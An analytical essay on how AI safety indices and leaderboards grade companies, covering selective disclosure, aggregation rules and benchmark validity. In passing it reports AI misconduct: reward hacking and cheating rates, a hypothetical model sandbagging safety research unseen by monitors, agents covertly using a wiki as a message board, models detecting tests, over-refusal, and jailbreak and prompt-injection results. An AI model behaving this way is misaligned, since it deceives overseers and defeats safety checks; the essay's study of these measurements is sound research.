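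Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions of a model are equally good, because every score includes some luck. If the luck follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 scores will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and the best of 27 about 2. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, and the copies finished 17 points apart. If that gap is typical, the best score from 27 identical copies would be roughly 30 points too high. In practice the versions differ, so part of the gain from testing many of them is a real improvement.

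The operators of Chatbot Arena replied that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. Several of the critics also worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. Withholding those scores is reasonable, but the operators could still have published the number of versions each developer submitted. Readers need that number to know how much to discount the winner's score.

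With Llama 4, Meta also submitted one version to the leaderboard and released another. The submitted version, an experimental one tuned for conversation, ranked second. When the Arena tested the version people could download, it ranked around 32nd. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules. Safety graders have the same problem whenever a company reports tests on a model that isn't quite the one it sells.

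A company can also choose when to publish. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known for many months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and were using it as a message board, but the public learned of it only in September 2026. An index that stopped collecting evidence during those months would have graded OpenAI without taking the incident into account.

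### Tests with different methods

Even a company that publishes everything can report a number that nobody should compare with anyone else's. Take a dangerous task that a model completes on 5% of attempts. A company that allows one attempt reports a success rate of 5%. If another company allows 20 attempts and counts the task as completed when any of them works, the same model scores

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

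The second company ran the more cautious test, since a real attacker can try more than once, but its model looks far more dangerous. The result also depends on which tools a company gives the model and whether it switches off the safeguards first.

Outsiders could correct for some of this if companies described their methods properly. Wan and colleagues found that developers run many evaluations on their main models but often give too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't rule out that the training data included some of the answers.

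Good test results are also useless if the test has little to do with the danger. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), one reviewer complained that companies usually leave out the reasoning that links an experiment to the risk it is supposed to measure. For example, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, the reports that companies published when they still said their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities didn't support that claim. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have since said that their strongest models might have such capabilities, and that safeguards prevent misuse. This is harder for a company to prove about itself, because it has to show that its filters stop determined attackers and that nobody can steal the model, and the staff who designed the filters are not the best people to look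 for weaknesses in them.

### Promises and paperwork

A grader who can't see what a company does may give it credit for its promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised to share evaluation results. A score based on that written promise would not have fallen after the release.

xAI is not the only company to fall short. Stanford University (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for its main Llama 4 model, and that Google was so late with the documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Graders can catch failures like these because a missing document is visible. They can't easily catch a company that promises to restrict access to its model internally and doesn't.

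In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to grade conduct instead of promises. They scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight commitments made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%. A sensible company keeps many details of its security private, so this low score doesn't mean that most companies leave their models unprotected. Checking promises against public disclosures is better than taking them at face value, but it again raises the problem of how to interpret what companies don't disclose.

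Companies that prepare their own reports and discuss them at length with the researchers score considerably higher on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores depend a good deal on how much effort a company puts in. The published 2025 scores average about 54 out of 100 for the seven companies that submitted reports and about 25 for the six that left the researchers to find the evidence.

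Submitting a report does not explain all of this gap. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses, averaged 78 and would probably have done well without submitting reports. The other four companies that submitted them, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged about 37. Anthropic submitted no report but satisfied almost every indicator that OpenAI satisfied, and some others. So a report helps, but a company that already publishes a lot can do without one.

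Some reward for effort is fair in a transparency index, since writing a report is a way of being transparent, but it is harder to defend in a safety score. Answering FLI's survey helps a company twice, because it counts as an indicator in the Information Sharing domain and the answers provide evidence for other indicators. A small company with careful engineers but nobody to fill in questionnaires would score lower than it deserves.

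### GuideLight's grades and the companies' replies

In August 2026, GuideLight AI Standards graded Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI on whether they were ready for a model that tries to escape human control. According to Inc. Russia, GuideLight used public material to assess how well the companies log and monitor what their systems do internally, whether they stop a system after repeated violations, and whether they bring in independent auditors. Above all, it looked for a containment plan, which sets out in advance whose access the company will cut off, who may keep working with the model, and when to shut it down completely. Most of the five had published no such plan. OpenAI got the best result, and Anthropic and Meta got the worst.

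A Google spokesperson replied that the report did not reflect all of the company's safety measures, but didn't answer when asked whether Google had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say and referred to its existing system for assessing risks. OpenAI said it had a procedure for restricting access, suspending work and shutting a model down, and that it had already used the procedure.

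The companies have a point, because GuideLight could grade only what it could see, and a company might have an excellent plan that it hasn't published. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted in the same article, gave a believable reason for keeping such a plan private. If a company makes very specific public promises and then breaks them, somebody may sue it for false advertising. Disclosure is therefore riskiest for the companies that write the most precise plans.

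But the excuse justifies withholding a plan's details much better than it justifies refusing to say whether a plan exists. Saying "yes, we have one" reveals no secrets and creates little legal risk. Google's and Meta's failure to answer a direct question is therefore stronger evidence that they have no plan than the absence of a document from their websites, though it still isn't proof. OpenAI's answer is better, but it is an unverified statement by the company that benefits from it. A fair grade would separate whether a company has published a plan from whether it has one. GuideLight can answer the first question with confidence, but the second should stay open until somebody outside the company has read the document.

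### When candour costs points

Self-reporting can also make a company look worse than it is, as when it finds a problem, reports it honestly and scores lower than competitors that said nothing.

Alibaba took that risk when its researchers reported that the ROME agent had mined cryptocurrency. A more awkward case would be a company that tests its model, finds that it quietly does worse work on safety research than on other tasks, and publishes the result while admitting that its own monitoring missed the problem.

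Such a report would be bad news about both the model and the company's ability to supervise it, and a grader shouldn't ignore it. But a grader who takes points from that company and not from its competitors is assuming that the competitors' models would pass the same test. Nobody outside those companies knows whether the models would pass, or whether anyone there has run the test.

Counting incidents has the same flaw in a simpler form. Suppose two companies' models each have ten serious faults. One company searches hard and finds eight, the other barely looks and finds two, and both publish everything they find. A score that subtracts a point for each published fault would take eight points from the careful company and only two from the careless one, so the careless company would look safer. Managers would learn that the easiest way to improve their score is to stop searching.

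Giving full marks for honesty would also be a mistake, because a company could then get a good grade just by admitting to poor results. Using separate indicators for running a test and for its result helps with this problem, as it does with missing results. A company that discloses a poor result gets credit for running the test and loses points only for what it found.

### What disclosure laws can force into the open

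A legal duty to disclose can take away some of a company's choice about what to reveal. California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Inc. Russia reports that a similar law in New York, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which brings companies a little closer to Grossman's seller, who can't lie.

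The law works best on things that anyone can see, such as whether a framework exists, and is much weaker on whether the framework is any good. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework is still legally unclear. Most companies also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, and commitments worded this way are hard to violate. The threat of a $1 million fine may even encourage vaguer wording. SaferAI encourages firmer wording by giving higher marks for firm commitments, though a low score probably worries a company's lawyers less than a fine does.

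Companies also give regulators evidence that graders can't see, as some laws allow or require. In California, developers report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public, and may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. A regulator may therefore know a lot about a company that looks secretive in a public index. Graders can't take this evidence into account unless the regulator publishes something about it.

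A duty to publish results can backfire if there is no duty to run the test. Suppose a model has an even chance of deserving an 80 or a 40, and readers assume 60 if there has been no test. If a company must publish whatever it finds, its expected score from testing is also 60, and it has to pay for the test. A company that cares only about its grade has no reason to run it. Disclosure laws therefore need to specify which tests a company must run, or let readers see which ones it has skipped.

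### What auditors can check

Someone with access to a company's internal records could answer many questions that public documents leave open. FLI credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits in its safety framework and recommends that Google DeepMind and Meta arrange audits too.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information, who check both a company's claims and how its practices compare with relevant standards. They distinguish levels of assurance, from a limited audit at one point in time to continuous checking that could detect deliberate deception by the company. A short audit can establish that Google has a containment plan, that a company ran the tests it reported, and that it didn't leave out tests with bad results, but not that staff will follow the plan when something goes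 wrong or that the plan would work.

An internal audit team has even better access but less independence. The EU Code's eighth commitment requires companies to make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that their risk management is adequate. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how internal auditors could provide this assurance, for example by checking whether evaluations are valid and whether access controls work. Few companies have committed to anything similar. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded got 0% for internal audit. Internal auditors work for the company, so even a very good team's findings are company-supplied evidence. Those findings can make a company safer without giving outsiders much more reason to believe that it is safer.

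Outside auditors don't automatically solve this problem. An auditor's findings count as independent evidence only if the company can neither control nor veto them, and a company that chooses and pays its auditor may have some influence over both the questions and the answers. FLI's latest survey sensibly asks companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to the people who test their models, although the companies also supply those answers. The contract will matter more than the auditor's reputation, because if the company can stop publication, readers will again see only the favorable findings.

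Auditors who test models as well as read documents will also face the limits that outside testers already face. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), researchers often share a single connection to a model with other testers, reach its usage limits quickly and run out of time before the release. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that models are also getting better at recognising when they are being evaluated. An auditor with full access to a company's records can overcome the limits on access and time, but not a model's ability to recognise tests. If a model behaves differently during tests, a report can be wrong about how it behaves in use even if an auditor has honestly confirmed every number.

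Voluntary audits could also make the evidence more uneven. If only companies that already disclose a lot agree to them, graders will learn more about those companies and nothing new about the rest. And if auditors find serious problems and publish them, the audited companies could lose points while uninspected companies with similar problems do not.

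## Can different kinds of safety be added into one number?

Even if auditors had checked every claim and nobody disputed the grades, anyone who wanted one overall score would still have to decide how far a good whistleblowing policy makes up for a poor plan for controlling advanced AI. That is partly a question of values, so auditors can't settle it. In practice, the answer changes some companies' ranks much more than others'.

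### What an average takes for granted

Grades need a common scale before anyone can average them. On FLI's scale for turning letters into numbers, going from an F to a D- adds 0.7 points, about twice as much as any other step, which adds 0.3 or 0.4. These step sizes come from American schools, and nobody chose them with AI in mind. Averaging also assumes that a C for Governance is equivalent to a C for Current Harms.

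Weights then work like exchange rates. If two domains have weights wᵢ and wⱼ, a company that loses one point in the first can offset the loss by gaining wᵢ/wⱼ points in the second. FLI's six domains have equal weights, so the rate is one for one. A company that slips from a C to a D for Current Harms can recover its old score by rising from a D+ to a C+ for Information Sharing. This is called *compensation*, and it is reasonable here only if better disclosure makes up for more harm.

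When two companies have different strengths, the weight given to each kind of safety can decide which one ranks higher. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) presents an index that uses 19 public benchmarks to grade models on four kinds of risk. Its company scores include 59.6 out of 100 for xAI and 59.3 for Z.ai. xAI did better on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, while Z.ai did better on loss of control and manipulation. Each category counts for 25%. If manipulation counted for 29% and the others shared the rest equally, Z.ai would be ahead, and it would be hard to justify choosing 25% over 29%.

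### Average, geometric mean and minimum

For grades x₁, x₂, … xₙ and weights that add up to 1, three common aggregation rules are:

arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

minimum = the lowest of x₁, x₂, … xₙ

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies the grades, so a very low grade is harder to make up for with high ones. The minimum is the lowest grade, so higher grades can't make up for it.

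Here are the results of applying each rule, with equal weights, to the July 2026 letter grades from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The averages are lower than FLI's published scores because the letter grades round each domain's score down.

| Company | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 (D+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 (D+) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 (D) |
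| Meta | 1.05 | 0 | 0 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0 | 0 (F) |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0 | 0 (F) |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0 | 0 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0 | 0 (F) |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0 | 0 (F) |

If each company's overall score is its lowest domain grade, Anthropic's clear lead over OpenAI disappears, because both got a D+ for Existential Safety. No company's grade in any other domain was lower than its Existential Safety grade, so FLI could get the same overall scores by ignoring the other five domains.

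The geometric mean gives companies more reason to improve their worst domain than the arithmetic mean does. If Anthropic raised its Existential Safety grade from D+ to C+, its arithmetic mean would rise by 0.17, the same as for raising its Information Sharing grade from B+ to A+. Its geometric mean would rise by 0.24 in the first case and only 0.11 in the second.

But if an F counts as zero, the geometric mean is zero for every company with an F, whether it has one, like Meta, or five, like Mistral. A grader could give an F a small positive value instead, but the score then depends heavily on that value. Meta's geometric mean is 0.80 if an F is worth 0.1, and 0.54 if it is worth 0.01.

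FLI's unrounded grades would avoid some of this trouble, because not every F is a zero. Mistral's overall score of 0.33 means its six domain grades add up to about 2 points. Its D- for Information Sharing provides less than 1 of those points, so its five Fs must provide the rest. At least one reviewer evidently gave Mistral a grade above F in one of those five domains.

### When the weights don't matter

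One company *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every domain and better in at least one, so no choice of weights can rank it lower. By letter grade, Anthropic dominates OpenAI, OpenAI dominates Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind dominates Meta. People can therefore agree on the order of these four even if they disagree completely about which domains matter.

Nine companies make 36 pairs, and dominance settles 31 of them. The other five are Meta against Alibaba, Meta against Z.ai, and xAI against Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek.

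Alibaba beats Meta only on Current Harms, where it has a C- (1.7) and Meta has a D- (0.7). In the other five domains Meta averages 1.12 and Alibaba 0.48. If Current Harms has weight w and the others share the rest equally, the two companies tie when

w × (1.7 − 0.7) = (1 − w) × (1.12 − 0.48)

which gives w ≈ 0.39. Alibaba is therefore ahead once Current Harms counts for more than about 39% of the total, compared with 17% now. A school that wants a chatbot for its pupils could reasonably give present-day harms that much weight. It should also remember that FLI had no benchmark results for Meta in this domain.

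The choice of numbers for the letter grades affects the ranking even less than the weights do. With equal weights, any set of numbers that rises from F to A+ puts the nine companies in the order shown in the table. Meta's grades, sorted from best to worst, are C-, D+, D+, D+, D- and F, while Alibaba's are C-, D, D-, D-, F and F. Meta's grade is equal or higher at every position, and higher at four of them, so its average must be higher whatever numbers the letters are given. The same is true of every other company and the one below it.

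Letter grades can hide small reversals, however. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ for Risk Assessment, but the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI leads the domain, so its unrounded grade must be higher. Anthropic therefore doesn't strictly dominate OpenAI, and a reader who cared only about risk assessment should put OpenAI first. But a C+ covers only grades from 2.3 up to 2.7, so OpenAI's lead is less than 0.4 points. If the other domains shared the remaining weight equally, Risk Assessment would have to count for about 57% of the total before even a lead of almost 0.4 put OpenAI ahead overall.

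Alibaba and Z.ai are a closer case. Alibaba dominates Z.ai by letter grade, because it has a D- for Governance where Z.ai has an F, and their other grades are the same. Yet Z.ai's published score is higher, 0.88 to 0.87, so it must have done better within some of the letter grades they share. These differences are too small to support ranking either company above the other.

Dominance also becomes rarer as the grading becomes more detailed. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's safety framework the highest total, but a combination of all the companies' best provisions would have scored far higher. Other companies must therefore beat Anthropic on some of the 65 criteria, and someone who cared mainly about those criteria could rank another company first. Because of the dominance chain, changing the weights *between* domains can't reverse the order of FLI's top four, but reviewers who weighed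 the indicators *within* a domain differently might have given different letter grades.

Another way to deal with disagreement is to let readers choose the rule. Emmerson and colleagues built a dashboard that lets users switch between averages and worst cases and trace each score back to its benchmarks. Of the 21 people they asked to try it, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. Adjustable weights may help an analyst more than a casual reader, who will probably look only at the default setting.

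### How dangers combine

The right rule depends partly on facts about how failures cause harm. Suppose each domain covers a separate way for a disaster to happen, and a grade corresponds to a probability of that disaster: 0.01% for an A, 1% for a C and 10% for a D. These numbers are invented, but risks can easily differ this much. If the disasters are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one is

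1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Three imaginary companies then compare as follows:

| Company | Grades | Average grade | Lowest grade | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Five As and a D | 3.5 | D | 10.0% |
| Q | Six Cs | 2.0 | C | 5.9% |
| R | Six Ds | 1.0 | D | 46.9% |

The average puts P far ahead of Q, although P is nearly twice as likely to cause a disaster. The minimum correctly puts Q first, but it ties P with R, although R is more than four times as dangerous. If the probabilities are small, their sum is close to the overall probability of a disaster. Adding risks is therefore reasonable, but adding grades is misleading because going from a D to a C may reduce risk hundreds of times as much as going from a B to an A.

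The minimum makes more sense when an attacker can choose between several ways of causing the same harm. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, applies this reasoning to the whole industry. Terrorists whom one model refuses can try another, so the public's safety depends heavily on the least protected capable model they can access.

FAR.AI tested how well the safeguards of four leading models resisted misuse related to weapons and cyberattacks. It measured how much an attacker must spend to find a *universal jailbreak*, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts their cost above $14,200.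 The average for the four models is more than $7,000, but an attacker who can use any of them needs only about $58.

This argument is about an ecosystem of models and shouldn't be applied across all of a company's safety domains. An attacker who can't get past a company's biological safeguards gains nothing from its poor whistleblowing policy. The argument does apply to a company that still sells an older, poorly protected model alongside its best one, if the older model is capable enough to be dangerous.

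In other cases, a strength in one safeguard should compensate for a weakness in another. Suppose a filter misses 10% of dangerous requests, and a separate monitor misses 10% of those that get past the filter. Together they miss 1%. If the filter got worse and missed 20%, the company could keep the overall rate at 1% by improving the monitor until it missed 5%. A rule based only on the worst layer would penalise the company for a weakness that another layer covers. But compensation works only within the same line of defence, because good lobbying behaviour doesn't catch dangerous requests that a filter misses.

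Emmerson and colleagues show how much a single model's score can depend on the choice between averages and worst cases. They reworded each harmful request in several ways and also put it into a realistic setting, such as a company's internal assistant with documents attached. Their average counts every version, while their worst-case score takes the model's lowest score on each request and averages those across requests. The worst-case score is stricter than an ordinary average, but it still lets a good result on one request make up for a bad one on another.

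All 18 models scored 14 to 37 points lower in the worst case than on average. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both averaged about 72.4, but their worst-case scores were 35.8 and 50.3. A user who never tries to misuse the model will care more about the average. An attacker can reword a refused request until something works, so the worst case is better for judging deliberate misuse.

If a company's overall score is its lowest test result, an extra test can lower the score but never raise it. These scores are therefore comparable only if every company has taken the same tests.

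A model's ability affects how much its faults matter. Emmerson and colleagues let users combine a safety score s with a capability score c in a weighted geometric mean:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

A capable model might have s = 85 and c = 60, and a weak one s = 50 and c = 10. If w is zero, only behaviour counts, and the capable model scores higher, by 85 to 50. If w is 0.5, the weak model scores higher, by 67 to 58, because it could do less damage even though it behaves worse. Both comparisons are useful, but for different questions. When w is 0.5, a company could also raise its score by making its model less capable, which is a real safety gain if the lost abilities are dangerous ones.

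A grader can also let a high score in one area make up for a low score in another, but only within limits. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scheme from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The scheme scores four components from 0 to 3 and adds them up. But how much the jailbreak increases an attacker's abilities sets a minimum and a maximum for the overall rating, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new can't get a high rating by being easy to find.

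The same could work for companies. FLI could, for example, cap every overall score at one full grade above the company's lowest domain. Anthropic's D+ for Existential Safety would then reduce its score from 2.66 to 2.3, almost level with OpenAI's 2.28. Anthropic could still get a C+, but no company could reach a B without at least a C in every domain. The size of the cap is as arbitrary as any weight, but readers could easily understand its effect.

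### Leading on one test and trailing on another

FLI ranks its top companies in the same order in nearly every domain, but tests of model behaviour give less consistent results. The tracker that Whitehead reported on is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December with 17 benchmarks, including 12 developed with Nvidia. Gray Swan also does private testing for AI developers, but it funds its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. The launch announcement gives no overall score.

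One of the benchmarks measures *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is checked instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

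Another benchmark measures *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes an earlier contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. On the new tracker, Google's models did best. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

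Google therefore has some of the best results on one test and the worst on the other. But these results come from different Google models, and Fakti.bg gives no reward-hacking rate for Gemini 4, so the contrast may partly reflect differences between models rather than between skills. A single score for Google would hide this too, since it would depend on which models the grader chose.

A percentage point doesn't matter equally on the two tests either. A model that hacks its reward may produce a program that only appears to work, while one hijacked through injection may send its owner's files to a stranger. A business whose agents answer emails from the public should worry more about injection, but one whose agents write code inside a closed network may care more about reward hacking. Both would do better to look at the benchmark that matches their use than at an average of all 17.

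### Is there one underlying quality?

Adding safety grades into one score could be justified in two ways. The grades could be imperfect measures of a single quality, like three readings of a patient's temperature that a doctor averages because each has some error. In that case, the grades should rise and fall together. Or they could measure separate parts of a total, as rent and food are parts of a household's spending. Such grades need not rise and fall together, but they do need a common unit. The obvious unit is expected harm, but nobody knows how to convert a grade for whistleblowing into expected harm, so publishers of overall scores have good reason to hope that the grades reflect one underlying quality.

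Researchers study this as *construct validity*, or whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two of the usual checks. Tests of the same quality should agree with each other (*convergent validity*) and be distinguishable from tests of other qualities (*discriminant validity*). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce a score perfectly while leaving out much of what it is supposed to cover.

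In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether safety benchmarks measured anything apart from general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models an ability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as maths and reading tests, and then calculated the correlation between these scores and the models' safety results. A correlation of 1 means both rank the models in the same order, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

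| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the correlation between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, is about 0.82. An average of ETHICS and TruthfulQA would therefore mostly have rewarded developers for making more capable models. Ren and colleagues called presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing". An average of ETHICS and the sycophancy test could have stayed the same while both scores changed, because more capable models did better on ETHICS and worse on the sycophancy test.

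A result that correlates highly with ability can still be useful, because a model that makes fewer mistakes may be safer for someone who asks it for medical advice. But that person could learn much the same from an ordinary ability test. The models in the study are also long out of date, so its exact figures may not hold for today's models.

In a newer, larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. Benchmarks that supposedly measured the same kind of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Their makers may define a concept such as bias in different but reasonable ways, or some of the benchmarks may be bad. Either way, a company's grade for bias depends on which benchmark the grader picked.

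Desai and colleagues found that the accuracy score on BBQ agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model. It is also part of HELM Safety, so a model may gain points there for reasoning well.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked directly for a single quality underlying models' safety results. They collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, and used the 134 models with complete results to see how few such qualities could explain the differences between them. One quality explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly, while three explained 77% and fitted well. The researchers describe the three as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and avoiding harm that depends on the context.

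How strictly a model refused requests was almost unrelated to how truthful it was. A single quality explained 47% of the variation in these safety benchmarks, far below the 81% for the overall rule-of-law score, so the case for combining the benchmarks into one number is much weaker.

Some kinds of safety even work against each other. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can get a perfect score on the first kind of test by refusing everything. Scale AI's *Fortress* therefore pairs every malicious request with a harmless one. It ranks models by their risk score but reports a separate over-refusal score beside it, so readers can see whether a model is careful or just unhelpful.

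Reward hacking is a narrower subject than safety, so tests of it should agree more, but they agree only partly. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* covers CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of cheating, at 11%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the next lowest, at 39%. Any OpenAI model on the list must have cheated at least 39% of the time, yet OpenAI had the best result on Gray Swan's tracker. Grok and Gemini models did poorly on both tests. The two results for OpenAI could both be right, because the tests count different kinds of cheating and may have used different OpenAI models, but a grader who used one test would still rate OpenAI differently from a grader who used the other.

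FLI's domain grades mostly rise and fall together, as the 31 dominated pairs show. This could be because careful companies are careful about everything, because companies that publish a lot do well everywhere, or because reviewers who admire a company in one domain are generous in the next. The grades alone don't show which explanation is right. A consistent pattern is therefore good evidence that the weights hardly matter, but much weaker evidence that the score measures safety.

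### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A theorem about voting, published by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951, seems to rule out combining different kinds of safety into one score. It also applies to companies if we treat safety domains as the voters and companies as the candidates. No rule can then turn every possible set of domain rankings of three or more companies into a single overall ranking while meeting three reasonable conditions. If every domain ranks A above B, the overall ranking must too. The overall order of A and B must depend only on how the domains rank those two, not on where they rank C. And no single domain may decide the overall ranking by itself.

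Suppose three companies rank A, B, C in one domain, B, C, A in another, and C, A, B in a third. A beats B in two of the three domains, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so majority voting across the domains doesn't produce a consistent ranking.

Giving points for ranks, as a Borda count does, avoids the circle but breaks the condition about C. Suppose A beats B in three domains and B beats A in two. With one point for each win, A leads 3 to 2. Now add C, which comes last in the first three domains and between B and A in the other two. With two points for first place and one for second, A has 6 points and B has 7. B has overtaken A, although neither company has changed and their order in each domain is the same as before. A publisher who combined ranks could change the winner by choosing which other companies to include.

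Arrow's theorem is about *ranks*, however, and FLI combines grades, which show how well a company did and not just where it placed. An average with some weight on at least two domains meets Arrow's conditions when they are restated for grades, because each company's score depends only on its own results. The geometric mean and the minimum meet them too. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an overall safety score, and it doesn't help anyone choose between these three rules.

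Arrow's impossibility theorem becomes relevant again if grades in different domains aren't comparable. Suppose company A has grades of 3 and 1 in two domains, and company B has 1 and 2.5. A has the higher total, 4 to 3.5. If a grader doubles every grade in the second domain, B leads 6 to 5, though neither company has changed. If only habit sets the size of each domain's scale, a fair rule shouldn't let such a change affect the result. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility then returns, even if the grades within each domain are fully meaningful.

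Grading on a curve causes a similar problem. If the best company in each domain gets 100 and the worst gets 0, a new company with an extreme result can stretch one domain's scale and change the overall order of two other companies. FLI's fixed descriptions of each grade reduce this risk. They matter more than the averaging that follows, because the average is only as sound as the reviewers' judgement that failing to publish a risk assessment and having no whistleblowing policy are equally bad.

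## Do independent scores agree, and how precise are they?

If overall safety scores measure something real, organisations that grade the same companies should rank them in roughly the same order. SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) have all graded five of the same companies. The table shows each company's rank among the five, with its score in brackets. It uses FLI's December 2025 edition because SaferAI finished its assessment before February 2026 and AI Lab Watch last updated its scores in September 2025. For Google DeepMind's AI Lab Watch score, the table uses the 20% that Stelling and colleagues cite, though the score was 21% in the site's July 2025 version.

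| Company | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | FLI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (34%) | 1 (27%) | 1 (2.67) |
| OpenAI | 2 (33%) | 3 (17%) | 2 (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | 4 (20%) | 2 (20%) | 3 (2.08) |
| Meta | 3 (21%) | 4 (5%) | 5 (1.10) |
| xAI | 5 (16%) | 5 (3%) | 4 (1.17) |

The three scores agree on the order of seven of the ten possible pairs among the five companies. All three put Anthropic above the other four, OpenAI above Meta and xAI, and Google DeepMind above xAI. Three random orders would agree on two or three pairs on average. FLI has since moved Meta above xAI, matching the other two scores, so the three now disagree only on whether Google DeepMind ranks above OpenAI and whether it ranks above Meta.

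The scores are less independent than they look, though. SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) the evidence behind its own ratings, and FLI's Existential Safety domain builds on AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research. All three graders also rely heavily on what companies publish. If Anthropic's documents make it look safer than it is, all three could overrate it.

### Why Meta beat Google DeepMind on only one score

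AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind four times Meta's score, but SaferAI put Meta a point ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that SaferAI grades only written commitments. Meta's framework is more explicit about how the company models risks and monitors a model after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also counted testing and research, where Google DeepMind had much more to show.

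This explanation works less well for FLI, which grades safety frameworks separately under SaferAI's four headings. In December 2025, FLI's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its framework and Meta a D+, while SaferAI ranked the two companies in the opposite order. FLI's reviewers may have cared less about firm wording, or let what they knew about the companies' conduct affect the grade.

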